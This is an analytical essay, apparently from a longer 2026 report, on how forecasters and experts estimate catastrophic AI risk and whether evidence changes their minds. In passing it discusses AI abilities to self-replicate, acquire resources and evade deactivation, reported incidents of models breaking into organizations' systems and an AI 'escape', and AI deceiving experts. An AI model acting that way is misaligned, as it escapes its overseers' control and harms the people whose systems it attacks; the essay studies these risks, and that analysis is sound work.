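With 11 people on each side, a few different participants could have changed the medians. Rosenberg and colleagues checked their rankings of cruxes by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same participants. For the skeptics, the order of most questions was largely noise, but the question about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples.

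The conditional estimates were also unstable. For example, concerned participants estimated the risk if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. The second figure was lower than their estimate without any disasters, perhaps because some decided that the disasters would frighten governments into acting. A change this large is a reason not to take the exact value of any crux seriously.

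How the institute chose participants probably matters more. The skeptics in the second study had already kept their estimates below 1% through a four-month tournament designed to persuade them. At the Harvard event, newcomers changed their estimates most. The fact that these 22 people didn't converge is therefore weak evidence about how eight weeks of discussion would affect someone who had never thought about AI risk.

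The institute recruited the concerned participants largely through one funder and one movement, and the group might have looked different if it had recruited from university computer science departments. Some tournament participants also had ties to the movement, with 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters having attended an effective altruism meetup. The skeptics in the project had reading to do and specialists to question, while the concerned participants had no similar course in skepticism and spent less than half as much time on the project. The project was therefore a more thorough test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of the reverse.

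### Who has to prove what?

Much of the debate stemmed from a disagreement about who had the burden of proof. Skeptics tended to think that anyone who predicts an unprecedented disaster should show how it would happen, and they found the answers vague. Concerned participants replied that nobody can specify in advance how a more capable opponent will win, and that people who expect humanity to keep control should explain how it would do so.

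An estimate of 0.1% needs reasons as much as an estimate of 25% does, so neither side of an argument about probabilities is right by default. When people have to make a decision, it can make sense to put the burden of proof on one side, because one mistake can do much more harm than the other. Regulators, for example, make the manufacturer of a new aircraft show that it is safe, without waiting for critics to prove that it will crash. Applying that rule to every new technology would block many useful ones, so people have to decide how large a risk must be before the rule applies.

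Some of the skeptics were close to their opponents on that question. Several thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and they were more likely than the concerned participants to name simple precaution as one of the best arguments for taking AI risk seriously. One skeptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high.

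## Do demonstrations and events persuade where arguments fail?

The skeptical forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 said real examples of dangerous abilities would worry them more than theory had. By late 2026, AI had shown some of those abilities. The people who have publicly changed their minds mostly came to expect faster progress, which bears on claim 1 of the AI risk argument. There is much less evidence that events have changed anyone's view of whether people will keep control.

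### What did the skeptics ask to see?

The best shared crux of 2023 was Rosenberg and colleagues' question of whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". Evaluators would have to see these abilities in the real world or in tests that closely simulated it.

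The question is about ability, so a model could meet the conditions even if it acted only on evaluators' instructions. One skeptic gave this as a reason not to be alarmed if the answer is yes. The model might barely have each ability and never use it to harm anyone, and people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards.

The evidence from 2026 covers only part of the question. Models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests, and one looked for money when it needed to pay for something. But the models had been asked to retrieve a secret, so these cases show little about whether a model could copy itself or resist being turned off. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed such cases at a Senate hearing on rogue AI that September. His testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), covered an incident involving OpenAI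 and the AI company Hugging Face, and patterns across the industry.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. The review covered AI automating research, not AI escaping. METR does not appear to have concluded that any model has all three abilities, so the 2023 question is still open.

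Another question in the study, closer to what happened, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which could include hacking on its own initiative. The models in 2026 did hack real organizations, but they were following instructions to attack something. Shelving a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is also not clearly the same as disabling a system.

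### How far would it have moved them?

The median skeptic initially estimated the risk at 0.1%. Here is how likely that person thought several events were by 2030, and what the estimate would be if those events happened.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk estimate if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find all three abilities in the METR question | 1% | 1% |
| AI causes a disaster, then a larger one within three years | 0.25% | 1.3% |
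| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% |
| A leading model proves able to deceive human experts for a sustained period | 5% | 0.22% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system | 5% | 0.20% |
| AI solves one of a short list of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% |

Even after a disaster that killed more than 10,000 people, the median skeptic would put the chance of an AI catastrophe from which humanity never recovers at 0.25%. A failed power grid, for example, could kill thousands without showing that AI could kill everyone. So when skeptics asked for demonstrations, they did not mean that one would bring them close to the concerned group's 20%.

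The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that AI has since taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median concerned participant had given such a result only a 10% chance by 2030, compared with 20% among the skeptics. The skeptics therefore forecast this better, and the result gives them no particular reason to adopt the concerned group's view of the danger.

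### Who forecast AI progress better?

The larger tournament of 2022 gives the opposite impression. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four on how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
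| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Suppose someone in 2022 had trusted the two groups equally about the pace of AI. If the four results amount to a single surprise, that person should now trust the experts about 2.5 times as much (24.6 ÷ 9.7). If they were four independent surprises, the ratio would be about 65:

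(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65

They were not independent, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four tests. The right figure is probably well below 65.

The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Superforecasters did better on some of the green technology questions. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which helped them with AI and hurt them with hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

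The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad result could still have expected AI to remain under control, because none of these tests measures whether a system would seek power or whether people could stop it. The AI results are good evidence against the objection "it's too far off", but they can't show whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of extinction risk.

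### What has changed on the expert panel?

Since mid-2025, the institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's impact would be by 2040. The scale ranks technologies by importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average answers of people who took part both times.

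| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved most and nearly caught up with the experts. But most individuals changed little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. Those larger moves were roughly 40 people rising and 29 falling, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

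The institute had not previously asked its panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, so these forecasts cannot show a change. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters expected it in 2047. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters had expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, five years later than experts did. The two samples differ, but superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress in AI's abilities than experts do.

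AI also progressed faster than some of the new forecasts implied. At the start of the survey, the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The superforecasters expected more from AI than the public did and were still optimistic about its effects. About 70% of them thought it would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public, which expected the least from AI of the three groups.

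### A disaster that many forecasters already expect

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the ninth wave, which asked about the chance of an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. If such an event did occur, experts thought there was a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives rough overall chances of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

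An event like this should have little effect on people who already expect it. The forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in systems such as power grids, which could happen whether or not AI will one day escape control. Someone who thinks such an event is equally likely either way has no reason to change their risk estimate when it happens. The event would surprise a larger share of the public, so it might change more minds among them, even though the evidence would be the same.

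The institute also asked about a global catastrophe in which AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, which could leave more than 7 billion alive and able to rebuild. Extinction is less likely. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. If the same proportion held on the new panel, its figures for extinction would be about 0.5% with slow progress and 2.5% with rapid progress. The comparison with 2022 doesn't suggest that experts have become more worried, but the newer panel includes many economists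 and policy specialists, and this difference in membership may hide a change in opinion.

The wording of the panel's questions has caused problems before. After the first waves, the institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked what share of panelists would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. A critic pointed out that someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario and someone 99% sure of it would both have to answer "30%". The institute corrected its description. Another complaint was that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, which left no option for people who expected less. The 2% in the newer figures may therefore not describe a future in which progress stalls.

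The institute finished the ninth wave on June 10, seven weeks before Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins. The survey answers can't show how the incidents affected anyone, but they would be a good baseline if the institute asked the same people again.

### Who has changed their mind, and why?

Some of the best-known changes of mind came in 2023. Hinton said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio changed his view in the months after ChatGPT came out, when AI had become good at language sooner than he had expected. Both had worked on neural networks for decades and presumably knew the basic argument for concern long before they accepted it. For people whose main doubt is that dangerous AI is too far off, seeing what a new system can do may well be more persuasive than another argument.

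In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes changing his mind on a similar question. He writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In an earlier interview with Limitless Podcast, he had suggested only a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, which is some evidence that he isn't exaggerating his past skepticism, as people sometimes do.

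AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but won a gold medal at the Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He also cites company figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel still needed an argument to get from theorems to superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research depends less on such insight. A laboratory mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient, so persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields may be enough. This is plausible, but METR has found that models remain weak at research tasks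 that require judgment. Patel had also been debating the question with other people for months, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the mathematics rather than those conversations.

Other people who knew about the same results were not persuaded. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and reported that "this is not what I am seeing at all". According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil still gives only about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. People who change their minds are also more likely to write an essay about it than people who don't, so a list of converts can't show how common conversion is.

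Patel's essay is about how soon AI will become extremely capable. Someone could accept all of it and still expect people to stay in charge.

### Did anyone become less worried?

The clearest examples come from the 2023 study, where six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public awareness had grown enough to make a slowdown more likely. This participant now expected people to do more about the risk, but had not learned that AI was safer than it seemed.

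Warnings can lower a risk estimate as well as raise one. Some concerned participants said a yes answer to the METR question would reassure them, because it would mean evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to act before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

The concerned participants of 2023 also said they would become much less worried if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. One of the five, Paul Christiano, does not sound reassured. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50%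 if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Soares, another of the five, was still making the case for extreme danger at Harvard in March. If neither man halves his estimate by 2030, the other three would all have to halve theirs to meet the participants' condition.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the more he listened to arguments about an intelligence explosion, the more he doubted that this was the right discussion to have. His doubt is about how to frame AI safety, and a person could come to share it without becoming any less worried about AI.

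### Did the 2026 incidents change public opinion?

Polls by different organizations are only roughly comparable, and the result depends heavily on the choice of polls. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too quickly was 63% in Pew's February poll and 64% in the Associated Press and NORC poll in September, after the incidents. But concern about AI ending or threatening humanity was 28 points higher in Quinnipiac's September poll than in YouGov's spring poll, although Quinnipiac's wording was easier to agree with.

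The first pair has more similar wording, but it may be a poor test. Someone who already thought AI was moving too quickly would give the same answer after hearing about a break-in, even if it frightened them. The Engagious focus groups responded better to a script about a real escape, but that script differed from the earlier one in other ways.

A better test would compare people who answered the same poll just before and just after an incident became public. If a poll ran from July 27 to August 2, for example, researchers could compare interviews from before July 30, when Anthropic disclosed its first incidents, with later ones. They would need to check that the two groups were similar, since people who answer a survey at once may differ from those who need reminders. The comparison would also measure only the first reaction, which might fade within weeks.

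### Separating events from news and peers

Even that test would measure the effect of the news coverage, because hardly anyone saw the incidents themselves. People read about them under a particular headline, with quotes from particular experts, or heard about them from a friend who was already alarmed. The same break-in could be described to one person as proof of rogue AI and to another as a mistake in setting up a test. To separate the effect of the facts from the effect of their presentation, researchers could randomly assign people to read a bare account of an incident, or the same account with comments from either an alarmed expert or a calm one.

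Peers complicate things further, since the most informative question for each side in 2023 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Following a well-informed friend is often sensible, but it becomes a mistake when several friends are reacting to one piece of evidence. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1%, and an incident is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as it is if AI is safe. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise to about 3%. If the person then hears from three alarmed friends and treats each one's reaction as new evidence of the same strength, it rises to 45%:

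- Incident alone: odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, or about 3%
- Incident counted four times: odds of 1 to 99 become 81 to 99, or 45%

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, may have spread in this way. Patel relies on it in his essay, and Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it led many people to shorten their timelines, though he gives no count. A reader who treats the two writers' alarm as separate evidence may be counting the same estimate twice.
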